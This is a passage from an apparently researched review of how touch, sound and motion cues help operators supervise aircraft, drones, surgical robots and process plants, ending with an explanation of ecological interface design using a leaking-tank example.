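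In *The Effects of Haptic Feedback on a Pilot Monitoring's Performance*, Wolfert (2024) tested whether linked sticks help a pilot catch a colleague's mistake, which a survey can't show. Twenty airline pilots, in an A320 simulator that did not move, each monitored a captain from the research team who deliberately made two kinds of error. On some landings, the captain did not raise the nose before touchdown. On some take-offs, the captain pulled back so hard and for so long that the tail would hit the runway. Each participant faced each error once with linked sticks and once with unlinked sticks, and half started with the linked sticks.

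| Outcome, out of 20 runs | Linked sticks | Unlinked sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Bad landing: the monitoring pilot took over | 16 | 9 |
| Bad landing: the monitoring pilot gave a spoken warning | 15 | 3 |
| Bad landing: touchdown exceeded the aircraft's limit | 3 | 13 |
| Bad take-off: spoken warning before the tail hit | 12 | 1 |
| Bad take-off: the tail hit the runway | 6 | 16 |

These differences are large, but the two designs differed in more than feel. A pilot has to press a button to take over with an unlinked stick. Otherwise the computer adds the two pilots' inputs, so a full push by one cancels a full pull by the other. The linked sticks needed no button. Five of the nine take-overs with unlinked sticks on landing went wrong because the pilot did not press the button, and in two cases the pilot also pushed the stick forward, which made the landing harder.

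The spoken warnings are better evidence that the feel of the stick mattered, because pilots didn't have to press a button to give them. With linked sticks, pilots warned the captain far more often in both situations. On the bad landings, the cue was again a lack of movement. The stick should have started to come back at about 50 feet, and pilots resting a hand on it could feel that it hadn't.

The take-off result may not fully apply to real flights. In trial runs at the normal speed, the tail hit the runway after about 2.4 seconds of full pull. Wolfert considered this too short for anyone to step in, so the captain began lifting the nose 20 knots slower, which extended the time to 3.4 seconds. Successful take-overs with linked sticks came an average of 2.4 seconds after the captain began to pull, so many of them would probably have been too late in a normal take-off.

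Wolfert also excluded a 21st participant, a close friend of the captain, who trusted the captain so much that they did not intervene on any run. This is only one case, but pilots often trust their colleagues, and feeling an unusual input may not be enough to make them question it.

Wolfert collected investigators' reports from 2009 to 2018 and compared them with the number of flights, which accident reports don't provide, to see whether the problem shows up in service. Jets with unlinked sidesticks made about 31% of flights but accounted for 19 of 40 damaging hard landings and 54 of 129 tailstrikes. Their rate of hard landings was about twice that of other jets, and their rate of tailstrikes was about one and a half times as high. The association does not show that the sticks are to blame, because the aircraft types also differ in other ways, and Wolfert says the cause remains uncertain.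 The trials also leave open whether linked sticks would have saved Air France 447, whose crew had minutes at high altitude rather than seconds near the ground.

Linked controls may also help pilots learn. Wolfert describes a 1995 experiment in which Rees and Harris had 20 beginners fly approaches with linked and unlinked controls. The results suggest that beginners develop their control skills less well without the link, perhaps because they can't feel what the instructor does.

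Manufacturers no longer need rods and cables to provide it. *A review of active inceptor systems technology* (Qi, Whidborne and Lu, 2026) describes sidesticks with built-in motors that produce programmable forces. Wolfert's linked sticks were of this kind.

### Seeing or feeling another agent's commands

A pilot who feels the other stick move knows what the other pilot is commanding before the aircraft responds. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested whether feeling a controller's commands in this way would help a supervisor work out what the controller is trying to do. A hidden operator, standing in for an automatic system, used a sliding handle to chase one of three moving targets with a cursor, and kept switching targets. The supervisor saw the cursor and all three targets and had to say which target the operator was chasing.

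A little algebra shows why the commands should help. Let r be the position of the target, y the position of the cursor, and u the speed that the operator commands with the handle. Ignoring reaction time, an operator who moves faster the further the cursor is from the target follows the rule

u = K(r − y)

where K is how strongly the operator reacts. Rearranging gives

r = y + u/K

If K is 4.3 per second and the handle's command, u, is 8.6 centimeters per second to the right, the target must be 2 centimeters to the right of the cursor. A supervisor who can't see or feel u has to assume the target is roughly where the cursor is. In a computer simulation with a reaction delay of 0.14 seconds, using u cut the typical error in locating the target from 0.66 to 0.46 units.

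Ten people then tried the task in three conditions: with no access to the handle's movement, with a copy of the handle moving in front of them, and with a hand resting on that copy so they could feel it move.

| | No command | Saw the handle | Felt the handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the correct target | 86.6% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Average delay in noticing a switch | 0.61 s | 0.56 s | 0.49 s |
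| Operator's own tracking error | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.45 |

The only significant difference was in accuracy, between seeing the handle and feeling it. Feeling it was not significantly better than having no command. But the operator tracked the targets less well in both conditions with a moving copy, partly because the connected handles were heavier. Supervisors' performance depended strongly on the operator's, so this may have hidden some of the benefit of touch.

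The experiment is weaker evidence that touch beats vision. Participants had practiced feeling the handle move but not watching it, and watching it divided their attention between the handle and the screen. Some said they ignored the handle when they could only see it, or found it distracting, which recalls the airline crews who overlooked a turning control wheel. An arrow on the cursor showing the commanded speed would have been a fairer test of vision, because participants could have used it without looking away from the targets.

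## Teleoperation experiments: touch, motion and sound at a distance

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a machine from a distance through a communication link, is the clearest test of how much informal cues help. An airline pilot who can't feel a colleague's stick still feels the aircraft turn and hears its engines, but a remote operator loses nearly all such cues at once. Experimenters can then restore them one at a time, for example by playing engine noise or applying force through the control stick, and measure whether the operator does better.

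Experimenters seldom restore the original cue, which weakens the test. Most build a substitute, such as a control stick that jolts when a drone hits turbulence, so a disappointing result may only mean that the substitute was poor.

### What the link removes and what it adds

Williams (2008), in *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, compared what onboard and remote pilots can perceive. The comparison, made for the FAA, draws on official guidance, expert advice and a questionnaire sent to drone manufacturers. It leaves out drones that the pilot watches directly.

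| Event | Sources of information on board | Sources for a remote pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | 6 | 2 |
| Icing | 6 | 1 |
| Stall | 6 | 2 |
| Turbulence | 4 | 2 |
| Unusual attitude | 4 | 1 |
| Change of engine power | 4 | 1 |

When an engine fails, a pilot on board may hear it change, feel the airframe shake and notice different forces on the controls. If the aircraft has several engines, the pilot may also feel it swing to one side. A remote pilot gets only the engine displays and a warning sound, which the pilot on board has too. When ice builds up, a remote pilot may have only the engine displays.

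These counts are crude because they weight every cue equally and leave out the nose cameras that some drones carry. Williams considers it more important that people notice a change in sound, vibration or acceleration without looking for it, whereas a remote pilot has to be looking at the right part of the screen to notice a change.

The link also removes smell. The crew of Swissair Flight 111, which crashed in 1998 after an onboard fire, smelled smoke three minutes before they saw any. The link narrows the view as well. Human vision spans about 200 degrees from side to side and is good at picking up movement at its edges, but a forward camera with a 60-degree view covers less than a third of that range.

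Delay is a further problem. The Predator, a US military drone, can take several seconds to respond to a command sent by satellite (Draper and Ruff, *Multi-Sensory Displays and Visualization Techniques Supporting the Control of Unmanned Air Vehicles*).

People who control ships or road vehicles from a distance lose similar cues. Mariners call their feel for how a vessel is moving and how it will respond to the helm "ship sense", and it comes partly from the vessel's roll and vibration. An officer in a control center on shore gets neither cue unless the system transmits it. A remote driver likewise can't feel a tire start to slip. How much a delay matters depends on the vehicle. In half a second, a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels about 7 meters and a ship at 10 knots less than 3, and the car usually has less room to spare.

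Losing a cue can also be an advantage. In cloud, the inner ear can make pilots feel that they are turning when they are flying straight. The FAA attributes 5 to 10% of accidents in general aviation to this kind of disorientation, and 90% of those are fatal. A remote pilot sitting still on the ground doesn't get the false sensations that probably misled the crew of the China Airlines 747.

### Drone accidents with missing cues

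Williams also went through accident reports on four US military drones and judged how often a lack of sensory information had contributed.

| Drone | Share of all accidents | Share of accidents involving human factors |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneer | 3.3% | 11.8% |
| Shadow | 16.6% | 80% |
| Hunter | 18.8% | 40% |
| Predator | 16.7% | 25% |

The 80% figure represents four of only five accidents. Many of the reports omitted how quickly the pilot became aware of a failure, so the true shares could be higher or lower. Even if missing information was judged to have contributed to an accident, that does not show that a sound or a vibration would have prevented it.

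In April 2006, a Predator B crashed in the Arizona desert after its pilot accidentally shut off the engine while handing control from one station to another. When the forward camera showed the nose dipping, the pilot thought the data link had been lost. An alarm sounded, but every warning used the same tone, and a technician thought this one referred to a satellite connection. The pilot should also have seen a display showing a loss of torque and an exhaust temperature warning.

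The system had therefore measured and displayed the failure, but nobody noticed it. Williams suggests that the pilot, who had flown ordinary aircraft, may have expected a real engine failure to come with changes in sound and motion. The absence of those changes would have been good evidence on board that the engine was running, but not at a remote station, where the pilot could not have heard or felt them anyway. Williams even wonders whether the pilot would have done better without the camera view, which resembled a cockpit window closely enough to create the wrong expectations.

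### Giving drone pilots sound, touch and motion

*An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (Williams, 2012) tested whether sound helps remote pilots notice failures. Sixteen pilots and 16 people who had never flown each took charge of a simulated drone for about 40 minutes. Half of them entered the drone's headings and altitudes, and the other half monitored an automatic flight. Each flight included four failures, of either the engine or the heading control, and participants had to press a button to recover. When something failed, a reading on the screen turned red. Half of the participants also heard an alarm, as well as engine noise throughout the flight.

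Without sound, 4 of the 16 participants failed to respond to an engine failure within five seconds. Everyone with sound responded in time. Williams reports the difference as statistically significant, but the numbers are small. If sound made no difference, all four slow participants would be in the same group about one time in ten by chance. The alarm and the engine noise were also presented together, so the result can't show whether the noise, the informal cue, added anything to the alarm.

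Sound did not help with heading failures, in which the drone slowly drifted off course and a warning came once it was 10 degrees off. Three of the eight pilots without sound noticed the drift and pressed the button before the warning, compared with none of the eight pilots with sound. Some participants had clearly noticed the drift, because they moved the cursor to the button and then waited. Among the pilots alone, a split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. Still, it hints that people who expect an alarm may put off acting on what they can already see.

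The results for touch are also mixed. Draper and Ruff describe an experiment in which the control stick of a simulated Predator moved when turbulence hit during a landing, in the direction of the disturbance and in proportion to its strength. Without this, pilots had only a shaking camera picture, which they could mistake for a video fault. Over 16 trials each, pilots rated themselves more aware of the turbulence when the stick moved, though the gain was smaller for mild turbulence near the runway, where they were already alert. But they also rated landings with the moving stick as harder because they had to fight it, and they judged its movements far too severe for real use.

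The moving stick seems to have helped partly because it used touch, and not only because it added a second warning to the picture. In a related experiment that Williams describes, a one-second vibration of the stick worked better than the picture alone or the picture with a one-second tone. A real drone would need a sensor that can distinguish turbulence from a single bump, since a stick that shook too often would become a nuisance.

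Other simulator experiments have restored motion and directional sound. *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (2014) reports that people hovered a simulated vehicle better when they felt its motion. Philbrick and Colton found that haptic feedback improved drone pilots' performance, while three-dimensional sound neither helped nor harmed it.

### Forces that push back

Researchers at Delft University of Technology used forces on the control stick to help pilots keep drones away from obstacles. A laser on the drone measures the distance to surrounding objects, and software calculates a risk field around the drone that is stretched in the direction of flight. Every object inside the field produces a push, and the software averages the pushes into a single force on the stick, so turning toward a building takes more effort.

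Lam, Delannoy and colleagues (2005) found in an early trial, reported in *Effects of Haptic Feedback*, that pilots with haptic feedback kept farther from obstacles and spent less time dangerously close to them. The forces helped most when the pilots could not see enough. Ho, Borst and colleagues (2017) report in *Increasing Acceptance of Haptic Feedback on UAV Teleoperations by Visualizing Force Fields* that later trials at Delft found significantly fewer collisions. But these pilots also reported more physical effort and frustration. They said that the forces were sometimes too strong and that they could not predict them.

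Ho and colleagues thought that pilots would accept the forces more readily if they could see where the forces came from. They had 12 people fly a simulated drone between buildings with the forces always on. The map showed the outline of the risk field on some runs, a simpler circle marked with the directions of danger on others, and neither on the rest. Across the 108 runs, there were 7 collisions with neither display, 10 with the outline and 9 with the circle. None of the differences in safety, speed or workload was significant, and neither was the rise in acceptance, despite the paper's title. Most participants liked the outline and some said it let them fly closer to walls, but the flight records did not show them doing so.

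Fifteen of the 26 collisions happened in a long, narrow corridor, perhaps partly because of how the force works. Midway between two walls, the pushes from left and right cancel out, so the stick feels as it does in open air. In *AeroHaptix*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also object that a joystick can push in only one direction at a time, and that it reduces the pilot's control and makes the drone swing back and forth. They propose using vibrations from a device worn on the body instead.

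A delayed link can make such swings worse. Suppose the readings arrive three steps late at the simple controller from the theory section, which removed half of the remaining error at each step. When the error jumps to 4, the controller does nothing for three steps, and then it keeps correcting for an error that is already gone. The error swings to −5, then to +6, and each later swing is larger than the last.

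A person steering by delayed video can make the same mistake, but can also learn to make a small correction and wait for the result. A force on the stick gives less opportunity to wait because it moves the hand at once. The force is both information and a steering action, so if it is out of date, it steers the wrong way.

Pilots on board a helicopter have had similar trouble. *Design of a haptic obstacle avoidance for low speed helicopter operations* describes a stick that tapped repeatedly near obstacles. Pilots in a flight simulator always knew which of three danger zones they were in, but the taps disrupted their flying enough to lower the helicopter's handling rating from the top level to the second. Substitute cues can also be too narrow. An analysis in *Haptic support for avoiding static and dynamic obstacles in UAV tele-operation* found that the Delft risk field would not handle moving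 obstacles well enough, so the researchers had to develop a different algorithm.

### Force feedback in robotic surgery

In robotic surgery, the surgeon moves hand controls at a console, and a robot copies the movements with instruments inside the patient. The patient may be only a few meters away, but on most systems the surgeon can't feel what the instruments touch. The robot applies whatever force is required to follow the surgeon's hands, so the surgeon can see where an instrument is but not how much force it took to get there.

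*The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) combined 56 papers, with 768 participants, that compared surgical tasks with and without haptic feedback. It reports effects as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. With feedback, participants used less force on average (g = 0.83), finished faster (0.83) and worked more accurately (1.50). If individual results follow a bell curve, the effect on force means that a typical participant with feedback used less force than about 80% of those without it.

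The benefit for force depended heavily on experience. It was 0.98 for people with no surgical training and 0.68 for novices, but only 0.15 for experts with years of practice. The 95% confidence interval for experts runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so they may gain nothing or a moderate amount. The benefit also depended on the task. Feedback had a very large effect on force when people guided catheters through blood vessels (1.72) and no significant effect when they cut tissue (0.16). Bergholz and colleagues used only peer-reviewed papers, so if disappointing trials tend to go unpublished, all these averages are too high.

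Force feedback has since reached a widely used commercial system, the da Vinci 5, which Intuitive launched in 2024. Sensors in its instruments measure pushing and pulling, and motors reproduce those forces at the surgeon's hands. The system does not convey grip or texture. In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* (2024), Servais, Rashidi and colleagues randomly assigned 29 surgeons who were new to robotic surgery to stitch artificial models and pig tissue with or without the feedback.

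*Force in robotic thoracic surgery* uses the system's records of 444 real chest operations by 73 US surgeons. Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function*, tested a Japanese robot that does let the operator feel its grip, by having six people move grains of puffed rice without crushing them.

| Task | Force measured | Mean or median force without feedback | With feedback |
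|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching practice, 29 novices | Push and pull | 2.53 newtons | 1.96 newtons |
| Chest operations, 73 surgeons | Push and pull | 1.79 newtons | 1.32 newtons (highest setting) |
| Moving puffed rice, 6 people | Grip | 2.14 newtons | 0.63 newtons |

The stitching trial is the best evidence of the three because participants were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. The feedback group made half as many errors (0.44 per exercise against 0.88), and independent raters saw less damage to the tissue. The group was significantly faster in four of the seven exercises but not overall, and mental workload did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some of the researchers work for Intuitive.

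Nobody assigned the feedback settings in the chest operations at random, so surgeons who turned the feedback up may have been gentler to begin with, or may have used it for operations that needed less force. The median force also varied with the type of operation, from 1.42 newtons for removing a wedge of lung to 1.74 for surgery on the esophagus. That difference is about two thirds as large as the one between no feedback and the highest setting.

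Lower force is also only an indirect measure of patient outcomes. Hard pulling can tear tissue, but none of these three results shows that patients recover better. Portolés Díez, Borghesan and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Haptic Feedback on Bimanually Teleoperated Laparoscopy for Endometriosis Surgery*, called the benefits unproven beyond simple exercises. Newer data extend the evidence on force beyond such exercises, but clinical studies can still be very small. *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* (Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama, 2026) covered 13 rectal cancer operations by a single surgeon, only three of which provided data with the feedback off.

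### How surgeons see force

Experts may gain less from force feedback because they have learned to estimate force by eye. Servais and colleagues call this skill "visual haptics". Soft tissue behaves roughly like a spring:

F = k·x

where F is the force, k is the stiffness of the tissue and x is how far it stretches. The surgeon sees x and judges k from experience. If tissue with a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimeter stretches by 4 millimeters, the instrument is pulling with 2 newtons. But if scarring has doubled the stiffness, the same picture means 4 newtons, and a surgeon who doesn't recognize the scarring will pull twice as hard as intended.

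The method also fails when x is too small to see. A suture thread hardly stretches, so its tension can approach the breaking point with little visible warning. This fits the result of the stitching trial, where force feedback significantly reduced only two of seven kinds of error, frayed and broken sutures.

Surgeons who operate through a robot can lose the sense of touch, and they have found a tacit substitute for themselves in visual haptics, which means judging contact by sight. Bergholz and colleagues note that the magnified, three-dimensional view in robotic surgery can even create an illusion of touch. The skill takes practice and effort. *Simulation training with haptic feedback of instrument vibrations reduces resident workload* reports a trial in which 12 trainee surgeons practiced five simulated stomach operations before operating on patients. Half of them felt the vibrations of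 the instruments during the first four. This group reported a significantly lower workload than the others in the fifth simulated operation, which had no vibrations, and again in live surgery. Feeling the contacts may have taught them what to look for, but the lower workload could also have other causes, such as greater confidence.

If that explanation is right, a restored cue can be useful as a temporary teaching aid, and designers need not always build it into the finished system.

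### Cues for steering and cues for supervising

Nearly all of these experiments tested people who were steering. The Delft pilots held the stick, and Bergholz and colleagues included only robots under a surgeon's direct control. People who are steering use cues to decide what correction to make now. A supervisor whose machine steers itself has to decide whether to step in, and the same cue can be excellent for one decision and useless for the other.

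When a person is flying a drone by hand and a motor starts to fail, feeling the drone tip to one side helps them level it. An autopilot corrects each tilt almost before it starts, so a supervisor whose seat moves with the drone would feel nothing. The supervisor might still hear the strain on the motors as a change in pitch. Motion is therefore the better cue for the pilot, and sound is the better cue for the supervisor. Because of this silent compensation, good results with steering cues, such as those for hovering with motion feedback, don't by themselves show that the same cues would help someone supervise an automated machine.

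Williams points out that pilots of highly automated drones may never feel forces and vibrations in the stick, because they don't have to keep their hands on the controls. Williams suggests an artificial engine noise that follows the engine's speed, so that a pilot would notice a change without watching the display. But this noise would convey only the engine's speed, so it wouldn't reveal a worn bearing. A microphone on the drone could pick up the sound of the bearing as well, but it would require sending more data over the link.

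There is little evidence on whether these cues help supervisors. In Williams's experiment on sound, half of the participants only monitored an automatic flight, and they responded to engine failures about as well as those who steered. But there were only eight supervisors with sound and eight without, and each watched one drone for 40 minutes. People may become less attentive over a longer shift, and someone supervising ten drones could miss the sound of one rough engine among the other nine. The experiment in which people felt an automatic system's commands through a handle tested supervisors directly, and it found no significant gain over having no access to the commands.

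A cue must also give the supervisor enough time to act. Cruise's remote staff did not have that time because they connected after the collision. To act in time, a supervisor needs to know how close the machine is to its limits. Helios, an experimental drone, broke up in 2003 when it flew into turbulence stronger than it could withstand. Its makers then added a display that warns of excessive stress on the airframe. Williams found no record, up to 2008, of another Helios accident caused by turbulence, but nobody had tested whether a pilot could respond to the warning in time.

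Many drone displays leave these margins out. On some, the airspeed is a number that turns yellow or red once it passes a limit. Until then, the pilot can't see what the limit is or how fast the drone is approaching it. The dial in an old cockpit had colored arcs around its edge, so the pilot could see both from one glance at the needle.

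## How ecological interface design works

The old airspeed dial showed a measurement together with its limits. Ecological interface design (EID) extends this idea to a whole plant. Designers work out which physical laws and limits link the plant's measurements, then draw those links on the screen so that operators can see when the measurements become inconsistent with each other.

### The problem of events nobody foresaw

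EID grew out of safety research at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where Jens Rasmussen and others began studying the reliability of equipment and instruments in the 1960s. They soon concluded that they could not judge a plant's safety without considering its operators. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) reports that in the 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents the group studied, the damaging errors arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated. In normal running, experienced operators could often make up for a poor interface.

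Operators handle familiar events through practice. For rare events that designers foresaw, operators have procedures or automatic controllers. When something happens that nobody foresaw, they have to improvise. Designers commonly chose a set of possible accidents, worked out what information operators would need to diagnose each one, and displayed that information. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that this method cannot, by definition, cover accidents outside the set.

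Accident records overstate how common unforeseen events are, because foreseen faults that procedures handle seldom become accidents. For the same reason, operators most need extra help with unforeseen events. Rasmussen and Vicente add, in *Coping with human errors through system design*, that human errors are not random and that neither better training nor an ideal interface could remove them all, because some result from the way people learn and adapt. A design should therefore also help people recover from errors.

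Ecological interface design starts from the relations that hold between variables when a plant is working normally, instead of from a list of faults. For example, water that enters a tank either leaves through the outlet or stays in the tank. A fault breaks at least one of these relations, so an operator who can see them all has a chance of noticing a fault that no designer anticipated. The display therefore has to show every relation that matters to the plant's goals, because nobody knows in advance which one will break. It also has to show every variable in those relations.

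Mass is always conserved, so if readings show more water entering a tank than leaving it but no rise in the level, either water is escaping by a route missing from the plant diagram or a reading is wrong. In both cases, the designer's description of the plant is no longer accurate.

The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who studied how people and animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do, such as sit on a ledge or climb a slope. Control room operators can't see their plant this way. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, illustrate the difficulty with a person who has to tie a pair of laces by typing commands to two robotic arms. The person can't see the shoe, and the job is close to hopeless even though 15 dials show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe.

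Conventional control rooms often have one indicator for each sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen compare such indicators to a ruler, which measures lengths, so a person who wants the area of a shape must know the right formula and calculate it. A device called a polar planimeter measures the area directly. An ecological display should likewise show operators the quantity they care about.

### Describing the work domain

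Designers start by describing the work domain, which is the system being controlled, in terms of its purposes, the laws that govern it and its parts. Describing only the operator's tasks would not be enough, because an unforeseen event may require steps that nobody has listed.

Designers describe the work domain with an abstraction hierarchy, which represents the same system at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for process plants and demonstrate them on DURESS, a simulated plant in which two streams of water feed two heated tanks.

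| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Meet the demand for water at 40°C from one tank and 20°C from the other |
| Abstract function | The flows and balances that govern it | Conservation of mass and energy in each tank |
| Generalized function | The processes that produce those flows | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water |
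| Physical function | The components, their settings and connections | Six valves, two pumps and two heaters |
| Physical form | Where the components are and what they look like | The layout of the equipment |

For any item in the hierarchy, the level above explains why it is there and the level below explains how it works. A heater exists to supply heat, which adds energy to the tank, which keeps the water at 40°C.

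These links help operators search for a fault. If a tank's temperature is wrong, they can first check whether its mass or its energy has changed unexpectedly. If it is the energy, they can check whether the problem is in the energy going in or coming out. If it is the energy going in, they can check whether the incoming water or the heater is responsible. At each step they can ignore irrelevant equipment.

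The analysis also shows that changing the amount of water can change its temperature as a side effect, because temperature depends on how much energy each kilogram holds. Adding 100 kilograms at 10°C to 1,000 kilograms at 40°C cools the tank to about 37°C. Heating the water doesn't change its mass, so operators should settle the amount of water first and the temperature second. In an experiment with a similar simulated plant, most people took about 12 trials to discover this. Vicente and Rasmussen expected people to learn it faster from a display that shows the connection.

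### From constraints to pictures

Once designers have the hierarchy, they write its relations as equations wherever they can. For the mass of water in a tank, the equation is

rate of change of mass = inflow − outflow

To check this balance, an operator needs measurements of the inflow, the outflow and the tank's water level. If one of the three has no sensor, software can calculate it from the other two, but the three values will then always balance, so the operator can't use them as a check. Designers can therefore use the analysis to decide which sensors the plant needs, as well as what the display should show.

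For DURESS, Vicente and Rasmussen drew the mass balance as a kind of funnel. The width of the top bar shows the inflow, the width of the bottom bar shows the outflow, and a scale at the side shows the level. A line connects the ends of the two bars. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay where it is. When the inflow is larger, the line leans, and the further it leans, the faster the level should rise. The operator can see the difference between the flows without having to subtract.

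*What does an ecological interface look like* (2018) compares four ecological displays that have no common form, and argues that the thorough analysis behind them is what makes them ecological. One of the four shows pilots the energy of their aircraft. Mulder, Borst and van Paassen explain in *Designing for Situation Awareness* why this is useful on an approach to landing. A pilot who is too high and too slow can correct both errors by lowering the nose, which converts surplus height into speed. Thrust and drag aside, an aircraft flying at 70 meters a second speeds up by about 4 meters a second when it descends 30 meters.

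### Skills, rules and knowledge

Designers using EID choose the form of the pictures based on Rasmussen's account of three ways people control things. Skill-based behavior is smooth, practiced action that needs little conscious thought, such as steering a car along a lane. In rule-based behavior, a familiar cue triggers a familiar response, as when an operator sees a high level and closes a valve. Knowledge-based behavior is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works. People can use it in new situations, but it is slow, tiring and prone to error.

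People tend to rely on skills and rules even when the situation calls for reasoning. The operators at Three Mile Island used the water level in one vessel, the pressurizer, to judge the amount of coolant in the whole system. This rule of thumb worked in normal conditions, but it misled them once the coolant started to boil and steam formed elsewhere. The gauge did not show that the rule no longer applied.

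Reasoning can also go badly wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. The people who used arithmetic were exactly right more often, but their answers varied more than ten times as much because some were wildly wrong. Judgments by eye were rarely exact but nearly always close. Vicente and Rasmussen caution that perception does not beat analysis in general, but they think perception suits control rooms because operators use the same display for years and can learn its patterns.

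From this account, they derive three design principles:

- To support skills, let operators act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve's setting to a new value. Small elements should combine into larger patterns, so that practiced operators can take in a whole group at once, as musicians read groups of notes.
- To support rules, give each constraint its own consistent cue. At Three Mile Island, a display of how close the coolant was to boiling would have kept its meaning in conditions where the pressurizer level lost it.
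- To support reasoning, show the abstraction hierarchy on the screen, so that operators don't have to hold a model of the plant in memory.

A single display should do all of this. It should let operators do routine work with no more thought than necessary, and show them the relations they need when they have to reason.

### A tank that loses a kilogram a second

Suppose an automatic controller keeps a tank half full by adjusting its inlet valve. Normally 7 kilograms of water flow in and 7 flow out every second. Then a crack opens and another 1 kilogram a second leaks out. The level dips, the controller opens the valve until 8 kilograms a second flow in, and the level returns to 50%. Because of this silent compensation, the level gauge shows nothing wrong.

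A mimic display is a conventional screen that shows the plant as a diagram of pipes and components. It would show a half-full tank with "8 kg/s" beside the inlet and "7 kg/s" beside the outlet. All the numbers are correct and within their limits. To discover the leak, the operator has to subtract one flow from the other, realize that the level should therefore be rising, and notice that it isn't. Most operators could do this for one tank if asked, but they are less likely to do it unprompted for fifty tanks, in which the flows often differ for a while as the levels rise and fall.

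On the funnel display, the top is wider than the bottom and the connecting line leans, so the level should be rising. If the floor of the tank measures 2 square meters, a surplus of 1 kilogram a second should raise the water by 3 centimeters a minute. After ten minutes the marker should be 30 centimeters higher, and it has not moved. A designer can make the mismatch still more obvious by drawing the missing water as a bar of its own:

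missing water = inflow − outflow − rate of storage = 8 − 7 − 0 = 1 kg/s

The bar shows that something is wrong, but not what. A leak could cause this display, and so could a fault in any of the three sensors.

| Possible cause | What is really happening | Opening of the inlet valve |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 8 kg/s flow in, 7 leave by the outlet and 1 escapes | Right for 8 kg/s |
| Inflow sensor reads too high | 7 kg/s flow in and 7 flow out | Right for 7 kg/s |
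| Outflow sensor reads too low | 8 kg/s flow in and 8 flow out | Right for 8 kg/s |
| Level gauge is stuck | 8 kg/s flow in, 7 flow out and the tank is filling | Right for 8 kg/s |

The valve's position, which belongs to a lower level of the hierarchy, can help identify a faulty inflow sensor if the supply pressure is steady, but it can't separate the other three causes. A field operator could go and look for a wet floor or a tank about to overflow, so a visit is a useful complement to the display.

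Measurement error also limits how small a leak the display can reveal. If each flow sensor may be wrong by 2%, the two readings can differ by as much as 0.3 kilograms a second when nothing is missing. A gap of 1 kilogram a second is clearly too large to be sensor error, but a gap of 0.2 could be sensor error alone. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that real data would never fit the equations perfectly, and that only experiments could show how well operators cope with the difference.

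### Showing the controller as well

The funnel shows what is happening to the water but not how much the controller is doing to keep the level steady. Adding the controller's current effort, its remaining authority (how much further it can go) and its goal would give the operator most of what they need to know about the controller.

Suppose the inlet valve can deliver at most 10 kilograms a second. The controller's goal is a level of 50%, and its effort is now 8 kilograms a second, which leaves 2 in reserve. If the leak grows by half a kilogram a second every hour, the reserve will run out in four hours and the level will start to fall. A bar that shows the effort rising toward its limit gives the operator those four hours to act.

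The bar should also have a mark for the effort that the present demand would normally require. On a busy day, customers might draw 9 kilograms a second, and an effort of 9 would then be healthy. If the mark moves with the outflow, the operator can see that today's effort of 8 is 1 more than the demand normally requires. The first officer in Norman's thought experiment gives the captain the same comparison by remarking on having to correct "more and more".

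The display needs to show the goal because a fall in the level from 50% to 40% could mean either that the controller is failing or that someone has given it a new target. If the target is drawn on the same scale as the level, the operator can tell which, unless the level gauge is faulty.

Many existing displays may not keep these things apart. *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces* uses control theory to set out distinctions that automation displays should make, and finds that displays in some nuclear plants do not make them. At first, the case for adding the controller rested mainly on reasoning. *Supporting System-Centered View of Operators Through Ecological Interface Design* (2003) noted only limited evidence that EID improved people's work with automation.

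### What EID can and cannot restore

EID can restore relations that a plant's sensors already measure but its screens don't show. Consider a worn pump that still delivers 8 kilograms of water a second at the right pressure. It gives the water 2.4 kilowatts of useful power, but its motor now draws 4.8 kilowatts instead of 4. Each reading may be within its limits, but the pump's efficiency has fallen from 60% to 50%. A display that compares power in with power out would reveal this, even if its designer had never thought about how that pump might wear. The noise of the suction boxes did the same job for the paper-makers at Frogmore, although nobody had designed it to.

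The same display would probably miss a bearing that is just becoming rough. If the roughness wastes 20 watts, the motor's power rises by only half a percent, which is easily lost in measurement error, while a person next to the pump may already hear it. If the existing readings carry no trace of that sound, no processing can recover it from them (the data-processing inequality), so the plant needs a microphone or a vibration sensor.

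Some cues may be hard to replace even with new sensors. Müller, Kessler and colleagues note in *Data in context* (2021) that human operators can perceive some states of a production process that instruments can't measure. EID also focused on vision at first. Vicente and Rasmussen's 1990 paper covers only visual displays and leaves the other senses to future research, although a designer could express a constraint as a sound.

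Operators at an ecological display see only the relations that the designer chose to draw, whereas a worker walking round a pump can explore the plant directly. In the shoelace example, none of the 15 dials shows the tension in the lace, which becomes important if a lace snaps. As Vicente and Rasmussen put it, "You have to trust the designer." They argue that a display based on conservation laws should still be useful in abnormal conditions, because those laws always hold. This is a good argument for faults that move mass or energy, but it doesn't cover an open fire door or a crack that hasn't begun to leak.

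A balance is also useless as a check if its values are not independent. Suppose the tank has no outflow sensor, and software fills the gap by subtracting the rate of storage from the inflow. With 8 kilograms flowing in and a steady level, the software reports an outflow of 8. The missing-water bar then reads

8 − 8 − 0 = 0

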